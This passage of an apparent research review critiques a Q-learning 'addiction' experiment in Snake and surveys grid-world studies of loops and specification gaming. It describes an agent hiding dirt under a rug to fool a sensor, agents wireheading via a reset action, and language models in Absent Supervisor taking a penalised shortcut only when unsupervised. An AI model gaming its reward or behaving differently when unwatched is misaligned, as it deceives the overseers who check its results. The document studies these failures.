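These figures compare eating the drug now with never eating one, in the worst case where the drug destroys all later reward. If it destroys less, an agent might reasonably prefer the drug at even lower values of k.

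The reward condition is still sufficient with the undiscounted bound, because a drug that beats a future worth 60 seeds also beats one worth 10. But it requires more reward than necessary, over five times as much at γ = 0.9, and obscures how strongly the threshold depends on γ. With the discounted bound, k must exceed 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and about 46 at γ = 0.99, compared with 31, 55 and 60 under the published condition.

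The growth condition has a different flaw. Behzadan and colleagues present it as necessary for V(drug) to be lower than V(seed), but any drug that adds more than one cell will generally leave the snake with less room than a seed would, and so with a lower value. The size of k doesn't matter, because the snake has already received the reward. The growth condition does test whether a perfect player would lose undiscounted return by filling up on drugs. It is therefore a reasonable check that the drug is harmful, which a study of addiction needs anyway.

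Redish's uncorrectable prediction error appears in the paper's background section but not in its equations. The drug is instead a reward of 20k, which an ordinary Q-value can predict exactly. The derivation therefore describes an optimal loop, although Behzadan and colleagues present it as an extension of a model in which learning goes wrong.

### The numbers do not meet the condition

The experiments used n = 8, L₀ = 4 and γ = 0.9, so the right side of the reward condition is 60 and k must exceed 55. Behzadan and colleagues ran a baseline in which the drug did nothing, a mild drug and a strong drug:

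| Setting | k | u | Drug reward | (k − 1)/γ (must exceed 60) | k/u (must be below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Mild drug | 1.5 | 4 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 120 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

The paper says the strong drug was chosen to satisfy both conditions. It satisfies the growth condition but misses the reward condition by a factor of more than ten. The mild drug also meets only the growth condition. The theory therefore guarantees addiction in neither setting, although the two were supposed to differ in this respect.

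Choosing better numbers within the published conditions would not have fixed the experiment. If k must exceed 55 and u must exceed k, one drug has to add at least 56 cells, growing the snake from 4 cells to at least 60 on a board of 64. The drug would also give an immediate reward of more than 1,100, when the best possible score from seeds is 1,200. A perfect player would therefore lose at most about 8% of its return by eating it, so the "addiction" would hardly be harmful. A larger board would not help, because at γ = 0.9 the drug must always fill more than 90% of the free space.

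With the discounted bound, both requirements are easy to meet. A drug with k = 11 and u = 30 gives a reward of 220, which is more than the discounted return of any drug-free future at γ = 0.9. Filling the board takes two of these drugs and gives a total of 440, compared with 1,200 from seeds. An experiment with these values could have tested the idea behind the derivation.

The reward condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may prefer the drug even when the condition fails, and a rough calculation suggests it should here. Suppose the drug is next to the snake and the seed is five steps away. At γ = 0.9, ignoring drugs and eating a seed every five steps is worth about 32. The strong drug gives an immediate reward of 120, so it would be the better choice even if it killed the snake. The mild drug gives 30, so it would be only slightly worse than ignoring drugs if it killed the snake.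 If the snake survives and keeps eating seeds at the usual rate, the mild drug is worth about 59.

It would therefore not be surprising if the agents ate the drugs in these experiments. But neither drug met the published condition, so the agents' behavior could not confirm or refute it.

### What the agents did

The agents used tabular Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, starting from an exploration rate of 0.99 and Q-values of 0. Behzadan and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran each test 100 times.

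The baseline agents earned the highest scores in training and testing. Agents with the strong drug came next, and those with the mild drug did worst in training. With either drug, scores levelled off at what Behzadan and colleagues call stable but suboptimal performance. In testing, the baseline agents ate many more healthy seeds than the others and only a few drug seeds, which they hit by accident. Agents trained with a rewarding drug ate slightly more drug seeds than healthy seeds. Consumption was similar for the mild and strong drugs.

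Behzadan and colleagues interpret the slight excess of drugs as a bias towards short-term reward. They also say that the difference was not significant, and that the agents may have learned a "balanced sub-optimal policy" and become stuck in a local optimum. They write that better exploration could fix this but would require more training. This explanation differs from their theory, which derives conditions under which a correct learner chooses the drug, because getting stuck in such a local optimum is a learning failure.

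The near-equal consumption is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for the drug. At γ = 0.9, a reward six times larger is worth waiting 17 extra steps for, and no two cells on the board are more than 14 steps apart. Unless the snake's body blocks the way, an agent that goes for the item with the highest discounted reward should head for the strong drug wherever the two items are, and eat seeds mainly when they lie on its route. The mild drug justifies only about four extra steps, so the agents should have eaten noticeably fewer drugs in that setting. Yet both groups ate the two items in roughly equal numbers, as would an agent that went to whichever item was nearer. The agents had probably learned to collect food but had barely learned the difference between the foods.

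All the training curves in the version that Behzadan and colleagues published in 2019 are plotted on an axis that ends at 200. If the curves show the sum of rewards, as the paper defines return, the baseline agents averaged fewer than ten seeds per game out of a possible 60. A snake that followed a fixed route through every cell and back to its start would score close to 1,200 in the baseline, where the route is safe because the drug adds no length. The agents in all three settings were therefore far from the best undiscounted return.

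On the same axis, the average return stays below 200. Each strong drug gives a reward of 120, so the snakes took fewer than 1.7 per game on average. Most of the repetition must therefore have come from new games rather than from one snake returning to the drug many times.

### Why lower scores are weak evidence of addiction

Behzadan and colleagues compare agents in different games. The baseline drug gives no reward and adds no length, while the other drugs give a reward and make the snake longer. A snake that hits one of these drugs by accident and grows by eight cells then faces a harder game, whether or not it prefers the drug. Lower scores could therefore reflect addiction, the extra difficulty or both.

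The scores also count the drug's own reward, so they do not measure skill at the original game. The strong drug adds twice as many cells as the mild one, yet the agents given it scored higher. Behzadan and colleagues attribute this to the larger reward. They are probably right, but that makes the scores weak evidence of which group was harmed more.

Showing that eating drugs lowers the agent's return requires finding a better policy in the same game. The paper does not compute an optimal policy or test a policy that avoids the drug when it is present. The growth condition applies to a player that fills the board, but for snakes that die after a few meals, the room that the drug uses up may have little value. One strong drug gives as much reward as six seeds, which a weak player might not live long enough to eat. At the agents' level of skill, eating the strong drug could therefore have raised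 their undiscounted return.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that, because researchers can copy an artificial agent exactly, the control in such comparisons should be an identical agent with the same history, except for the feature proposed as the cause. If that feature is the immediate reward in Snake, the control should have a drug that lengthens the snake by eight cells but gives no immediate reward. The published baseline removes both the reward and the growth.

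#### Missing details

The paper does not describe the states in the Q-table or give enough detail to infer them. A table that recorded only the positions of the snake's head, the seed and the drug would need about 250,000 states, and adding the body's position would require vastly more. A table small enough for the agent to learn quickly might record the directions of the seed and the drug, and whether each of the three cells around the head is blocked. With eight possible directions for each item, that gives 512 states.

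Such a table would leave out the snake's length, which the drug changes. The agent could not tell a short snake from a long one, so part of the drug's harm would be hidden from it. The agent might keep eating the drug because of the discount factor, this gap in the state or too little training, and the published results are not enough to separate these causes.

The amount of training is also unclear, because "iteration" could mean one move or one game. If it means a move, an agent with 250,000 states could have visited at most 9% of them. If it means a game, agents whose snakes died early had fewer moves to learn from. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving every agent the same number of steps, rather than the same number of episodes, for this reason.

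The paper omits the learning rate (α) and the schedule by which exploration (ε) fell from 0.99. It reports one discount factor (γ) and varies none of these settings, so it offers no evidence about how they affect the preference for the drug. It also names no statistical test for the differences it calls significant or not significant. The 20 training runs are a reasonable number for a small study, but 100 tests of a trained agent show little about how a newly trained agent would behave.

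The paper's choice of the undiscounted score as the objective is a good one. Patterson and colleagues recommend the same when the agent discounts rewards but the task does not, because they treat the discount factor γ as a setting of the agent. On that view, a snake that eats harmful drugs because γ = 0.9 is badly configured, and raising γ is the obvious fix to try.

### The 2019 version and later work

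According to SafeAI's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), Behzadan and colleagues presented a revised paper at an AI safety workshop in Honolulu on January 27, 2019. They kept the same equations and parameters, still claimed that the strong drug meets both conditions, and left the same gaps in the description of the agents.

The 2018 and 2019 versions describe the training curves slightly differently. In the 2018 version, the drug-eating agents levelled off while the healthy agent "enhances its cumulative performance", which suggests that the healthy agent was still improving. In the 2019 version, the drug-eating agents levelled off in roughly the time the healthy agent took to reach its peak. If the healthy agent was still improving at 22,000 iterations, the gap between the groups depends on when training stopped.

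No independent replication of the Snake experiment appears to have been published. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, drawing mainly on a search for work from 2022 onwards. They found only one study, on learned helplessness, in which a trial-and-error learner acquired a state with a psychiatric label through the outcomes of its own actions. They acknowledge that their collection is incomplete for machine learning, where researchers seldom use psychiatric terms, so they could have missed a replication described in other terms.

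Prasad's drug-tile experiment is the most similar to the Snake experiment. Its doses differed only in the bonus, so no group of agents faced a harder game. However, the agents used PPO rather than Q-learning, and the tile did them no later harm beyond the goal they missed. Like Behzadan and colleagues, Prasad cites Redish as the basis for the drug bonus but delivers it as ordinary reward.

Later authors still cite the Snake study for its theory. Metoyer, for example, describes it as deriving parametric conditions under which Q-learning agents develop "addictive" policies. This describes the derivation accurately, but a reader could easily assume that the experiments confirmed those conditions.

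### What a decisive rerun would include

The cheapest useful test needs hardly any new training. Someone could take agents trained in the baseline, which rarely eat the drug, and place them in the game with the strong drug. Their returns there, compared with those of agents trained with the drug, would help to show what kind of loop the original study had found:

| Baseline-trained agents' return in the drug game | Likely reading |
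|---|---|
| Higher, discounted and undiscounted | The drug-trained agents failed by their own objective |
| Lower discounted, higher undiscounted | Eating drugs suits γ = 0.9 but lowers the total score |
| Lower, discounted and undiscounted | No evidence that the drug was harmful at this level of skill |

The comparison would be imperfect because a baseline agent has never had to manage a body that suddenly grows by eight cells. A fuller experiment would begin with a four-by-four board, small enough for a computer to list every position of the snake and both items and calculate the best policy at each discount factor. The agent's table could then hold the complete state, which would rule out harm hidden from the agent. A second group of agents, whose tables leave out the snake's body, would show how much that omission matters.

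The rerun should also separate the effect of the drug's reward from the effect of the growth it causes. Besides the inert drug and the full drug, it should include a drug that adds length without reward and one that gives the extra reward but adds only a single cell, as a seed does. If scores fall just as far with the length-only drug as with the full drug, the result is explained by the extra length making the game harder. If agents seek out the full drug much more often than the length-only drug, the reward is attracting them.

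The main test should use values of k and u that make the drug optimal at a low γ but harmful to the total score, such as k = 11 and u = 30 on the original board. Calculating the optimal policy would give the break-even discount factor, at which taking the drug and avoiding it have equal value. Agents with discount factors above and below it should then train for the same large number of steps, with several learning rates and exploration rates. If they prefer the drug only below the break-even value, the loop would be optimal for their discount factor. If the preference persists above that value until they have trained or explored more, it would be a learning failure.

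Meal counts are a crude measure of preference because they depend on where the items appear. Experimenters could instead place the snake equally far from the seed and the drug and record its choice. With a Q-table, they can also read the agent's value estimates and check both inequalities that Behzadan and colleagues use to define addiction. The published experiments don't report either test.

Metoyer's study is a good model for the procedure. It ran agents with and without the tempting action on the same random seeds, so that each pair began alike. It also fixed its predictions before training, and 9 of its 23 hypotheses were unsupported. Writing down a prediction for Snake in advance would have meant comparing 5/0.9 with 60, which would probably have exposed the error before training.

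A last group of agents could use Redish's update, which the paper includes but does not test. Comparing them with the ordinary agents would also test the treatments suggested in the 2018 proposal, which were to retrain disordered agents in controlled settings or adjust their reward signals. Retraining might cure an ordinary agent that has overlooked a better policy, but any dose taken during retraining would strengthen the habit in an agent with Redish's update.

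## What small grid-world and game experiments can and cannot establish

The Snake study by Behzadan and colleagues does not prove that Q-learning agents become addicted, because neither drug met the published condition and no control isolated the drug's reward. A small experiment may be strong evidence for one claim about loops and no evidence for another. The claim may be that a loop can occur, that a named cause produced it, that it occurs often, or that it will occur in larger systems.

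### What each claim needs

A single clear case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a deep Q-network to clean a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. The reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, so the agent could earn it by carrying dirt to a bin or by hiding dirt under a rug. After 500 episodes, the agent hid two patches and carried none to the bin. Osei used one fixed layout and apparently trained one agent per condition. This is enough to support the paper's only claim, that the behaviour occurs on that layout.

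A very small problem can reveal flaws in a learning algorithm. Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem from 1995, showed that temporal-difference learning with approximate values can diverge when the agent learns off-policy. According to Patterson and colleagues, it has since exposed practical problems in algorithms that should converge in theory.

An experimenter can show that a particular cause produced a behaviour only by changing that cause and nothing else. Osei's second agent received a penalty for hiding dirt or leaving it undelivered. It delivered two patches and hid none. But it also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the unpenalized agent. This shows that the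 demonstrations mattered, so the comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed.

A designer can always build a world where a loop occurs, so estimating how often loops occur requires sampling worlds from a stated range. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated grids, cliff walks, trees and random decision problems, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each world they drew a true reward and an imperfect substitute for it. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, optimizing the substitute harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it. That percentage would change with a different range of worlds or rewards. It also excludes failures of learning, because they used an exact planning method instead of a learning algorithm.

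In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan provide a base rate for learning failures. They calculated an optimal policy for each of 155 deterministic benchmark environments, including 33 grid worlds, and trained PPO in each. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments but not in the other 60.

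PPO failed more often in environments where the action with the highest Q-value for a randomly acting agent was not the best action. It failed in 36 of 51 such environments, compared with 24 of the other 104. By this test, the Home example should be easy, because with r = 5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses at random has a Q-value of about 6.1 for the healthy option and 5.3 for the harmful one.

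An agent can miss the best policy without falling into a loop, so the figure of 60 in 155 does not estimate how often addiction-like loops occur. Nobody appears to have drawn a comparable sample of worlds with harmful options.

Whether a result from a small experiment extends to larger systems depends on what causes the loop. If the loop is optimal and the larger system has the same rewards and discount factor, a more capable learner should find it more reliably. A loop caused by a learning failure is harder to extrapolate from, because a different exploration method or a longer run may remove it. Testing for the loop in systems of several sizes would help in either case, particularly if the experimenter can show that the cause stays the same.

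### A reward with a fixed limit

Metoyer asked whether a reward with a fixed upper limit, which designers often assume is safe, can draw an agent away from its task. The experiments used PPO in two standard grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving either task quickly earns a reward close to 1.

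The agent also has three simulated needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent relieves it. The *drive* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. On each step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the fall in the drive, or loses reward if the drive rises. In the test condition, one action resets all three needs to zero.

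Over any episode, this extra reward adds up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because every intermediate value cancels. For example, if the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.30, rises to 0.40 and then falls to 0, the rewards are 0.45, −0.10 and 0.40, which add up to 0.75. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75, however often the agent presses reset. Discounting can't raise this limit, because the penalty for any rise in the drive comes before the equal reward for reversing it.

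An episode that leaves the task unsolved earns no task reward, so its return is also at most 0.75. If a layout has a solution that earns more than 0.75, every optimal policy for that layout solves the task.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts per task by finding each one's shortest solution and replaying it in the real environment. The median DoorKey solution took 17 steps. At γ = 0.99, its task reward is worth about 0.83, and pressing reset at the start adds 0.75, for a total of nearly 1.6 before a small deduction for needs that build up again on the way.

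In the settings with a reset action, the best solution returned at least 1.46 on every layout, almost twice the limit of 0.75. The margin was smallest in DoorKey without a reset action, when the needs grew fastest. There the shortest solution returned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again on the way raised the return to at least 0.97 on every layout, so solving the task still gave the higher return.

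In the best solutions to the settings with a reset action, the agent presses reset once or twice and then finishes the task. Pressing reset is therefore not harmful in itself, since it takes only one step. The agent loses reward if it keeps acting without ever reaching the goal.

Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments and assumed that the agent sees the whole layout, whereas the real agents saw only a seven-by-seven area. The limited view is unlikely to explain the failures, because agents with the same view usually solved the task when the reset action was unavailable.

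### What the reset action did

The table shows how many of 20 agents solved the task in each setting. *Normalization* rescales PPO's learning signal within each batch to a standard size.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 | 1 |
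| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, 2 of 80 agents solved the task when the seventh action reset the needs, and 71 of 80 solved it when that action did nothing. The two groups had the same other six actions and the same random seeds, so the reset must have caused the difference.

Another DoorKey experiment penalized the agent for each press. With a growth rate of 1/160 and normalization on, 3 of 20 agents solved the task at a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did at penalties of 0.1 and 1. Metoyer had calculated on a smaller grid that an optimal agent would stop pressing once the penalty exceeded about 0.011. The optimal agent solved the task at every penalty, including zero, so the agents that failed at low penalties were not behaving optimally.

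The agents' failure also looked little like compulsion, because they chose among their seven actions almost at random. A random agent would press reset, the tempting action, on about 14% of steps. The median rates in the four DoorKey settings were 6%, 10%, 19% and 27%, so in two settings the agents pressed it less often than chance. They picked up the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). Metoyer calls the result wireheading, meaning that an agent tampers with its own reward, but also says more cautiously that PPO failed to learn the task, which fits the evidence better.

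Why the reset action has this effect remains uncertain. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random presses reset so often that it already collects nearly all of the 0.75, so the extra reward gives it little reason to change. The rare reward for reaching the goal also competes with frequent small rewards for relief in the same batch.

The timing is consistent with this account. Half of the agents with a reset action had reached the goal by about step 27,000 of two million, but few learned to return to it. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned the task. Metoyer did not test the explanation directly or vary PPO's learning rate, its bonus for random actions, or the network size. A Q-learner might do better because it could record a chance visit to the goal in its Q-values and keep that estimate while it explored.

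### Findings that did not carry over

Some agents without a reset action collected relief another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This seems closer to an addiction-like loop than pressing reset does. At the fastest growth rate in DoorKey, the agents that did this had an average discounted return of about −0.94, far below the return from solving the task, because their other two needs stayed high.

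Whether agents looped depended on the normalization setting. In DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of 20 agents kept picking up the key with normalization on, and none did with it off. Someone who tested only one setting could have concluded that the reward produces loops or that it is safe, depending on the setting. Agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalization on and in none with it off, so turning it off is not a general remedy.

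In KeyCorridor, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training, with median peaks of 8 to 28 per episode depending on the setting. By the end of training, the repeated pick-ups had almost disappeared, and all 80 agents without a reset action solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that the behaviour would carry over to this task, and removed that claim from the paper's title after the prediction failed.

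Metoyer had used the discount factor, the growth rate and the size of the extra reward to derive an index of how tempting repeated pick-ups should be. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the index so much that Metoyer expected at most 2 of 10 agents to show the behaviour. Unexpectedly, 7 did, the same number as before. With a slower growth rate and a larger reward that restored the original index, none of 10 agents showed the behaviour, which was also unexpected.

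Ten agents per setting are too few to give precise rates, but these counts are enough to reject the prediction. They also show the limits of a break-even calculation, which gives the discount factor γ at which a loop stops being optimal. The repeated pick-ups were already a learning failure, so there was little reason for them to stop at a lower γ.

Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed. One of these was that agents get stuck because they discover the pick-up cycle before they find the goal. To test it, Metoyer had some agents start in the room with the goal early in training and expected at most 4 of 20 to fall into the cycle. Ten did, compared with 9 of 20 agents that didn't start there. Safe early experience had protected agents in the 22-state world, so an explanation that works for one loop may not work for another that looks similar.

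Metoyer set the predictions before each round of training, though the recorded times are self-reported. Without these predictions, Metoyer could easily have presented the normalization effect as expected and left out the failed discounting test.

### Language models in safety grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao offer some evidence about larger learners. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of four safety grid worlds. Their method, GRPO, samples a group of episodes from the same starting point and reinforces those that earned more reward than the group average. The untrained models scored poorly in all four worlds, so the habits they later showed came from training.

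Çağatan and Zhao report that in three of the four worlds, the models locked into a locally rewarding strategy before they had sampled the safe one. However, the three cases differ when judged by the reward the models were trained on.

In the boat race, the larger models stepped back and forth on one arrow tile and earned a reward of about 22 out of a possible 25, so they lost little of the reward they trained on.

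In a world called Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that deducts 30 points when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The designers' hidden score deducts the 30 points every time. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which is what a model would get by always taking the shortcut. That is a learning failure, since taking a detour under supervision would have earned more visible reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Those scores fit a model that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent, which is the best policy for the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao treat both results as the same lock-in, but the larger model may have learned its objective better.

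The clearest learning failure occurred in Island Navigation. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode after a few step penalties, instead of looking for a goal that would have earned about 45. At 14 billion parameters, the model learned to reach the goal in one run but did not reach it reliably in the others.

Several changes to training did not help, including giving credit to individual steps, showing the model more of its past moves and adding a bonus for randomness. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the lock-in but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the lock-in to the models' initial competence, since a model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward and never tries the alternative.

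This resembles the Q-learner at Home that takes the harmful option first and then keeps choosing it because that option's Q-value has risen. Both learners reinforce what they happen to try early. But GRPO has no learned value function, so it has no Q-values that later experience could correct. If every episode in a group earns the same return, the model also learns nothing from comparing them, even when a better policy exists.

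The language-model results make early lock-in more plausible as a general problem, but they don't predict how long a Q-learner would stay in a loop, because an epsilon-greedy Q-learner keeps trying its lower-rated actions at a known rate. That is how the addicted agents in the 22-state world eventually recovered. The language-model experiments at 7 billion parameters also used only three seeds per world, and two of the four at 14 billion stopped before the scores had settled.

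### Design features that permit a causal claim

Computing the optimum is the only sure way to tell an optimal loop from a learning failure, and it can also expose errors in the environment. Çağatan and Zhao also tested existing models without further training and reported that all of them nearly solved the whisky world. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9. An agent that avoids the whisky can earn at most 44, and one that drinks it and walks straight to the gold earns 51. GPT-5-mini must therefore have drunk the whisky in at least 55% of episodes. If drinking it had made the model's later moves mostly random, as in the original world, its average would have been below 44. The text version evidently did not reproduce the harm, so a high score in it is not evidence that a model avoids harmful options.

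The calculation is feasible for problems much larger than toy examples. Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables for shortened versions of 67 Atari games, with up to tens of millions of states. Random outcomes and limited observations make the calculation harder, but an experimenter may need only a bound like Metoyer's and one policy that beats it.

Matched controls should differ only in the suspected cause, but sharing a random seed doesn't guarantee this. Patterson and colleagues explain that two agents with networks of different sizes draw different quantities of random numbers during setup, so the same seed can place them in different starting positions. Giving the agent and the environment separate seeds avoids this problem and lets an experimenter detect a difference with fewer runs.

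A parameter sweep can test a prediction about where behaviour should change, such as at a break-even discount factor. In a sweep of bonuses in Prasad's drug-tile experiment, some agents ignored the tile even when staying there was probably worth more than reaching the goal.

Experiments should also vary the learner's own settings, because an effect seen at a single setting could easily depend on that setting. On one task in *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, lowering the limit on how much one update can change the policy raised the reward of three PPO-type algorithms from 25–34 to about 81.

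The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. With 20 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0 to 17% if none solves the task and 83% to 100% if all do. Twenty seeds were therefore enough to detect the effect of the reset action, but not to distinguish between two neighbouring growth rates at which 4 and 9 of the 20 agents kept picking up the key.

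*CRAX* found that, for average scores on its easier tasks, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On some tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning benchmarks, recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. That figure is for bootstrapped intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed scores and can be too narrow when there are few scores.

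Detecting rare loops takes even more seeds. If 5% of agents fall into a loop, an experiment with 20 agents has a 36% chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Long training matters because a loop that lasts through a short run may still be temporary, as it was for the addicted Q-learners in the 22-state world. Metoyer's agents trained for two million steps, which makes a quick recovery unlikely but does not rule out a later one. When the expected escape time can be calculated, as it can at Home, the run should last several times that long.

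Testing agents in a second environment shows whether a result depends on details of the first. In Metoyer's study, the effect of the reset action appeared in both DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but agents persistently picked up the key only in DoorKey. The comparison does not explain this difference. KeyCorridor turned out to be easier, so its agents may have stopped picking up the key because they learned the real task sooner. Making DoorKey easier in one respect at a time could test that.

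Patterson and colleagues warn that researchers who build or modify an environment may unintentionally design it to support their own algorithm. Similarly, someone building a world to produce addiction might adjust the drug until agents take it. An existing task with known results leaves less room for this, provided the experimenter chooses the added reward and the predictions before training.
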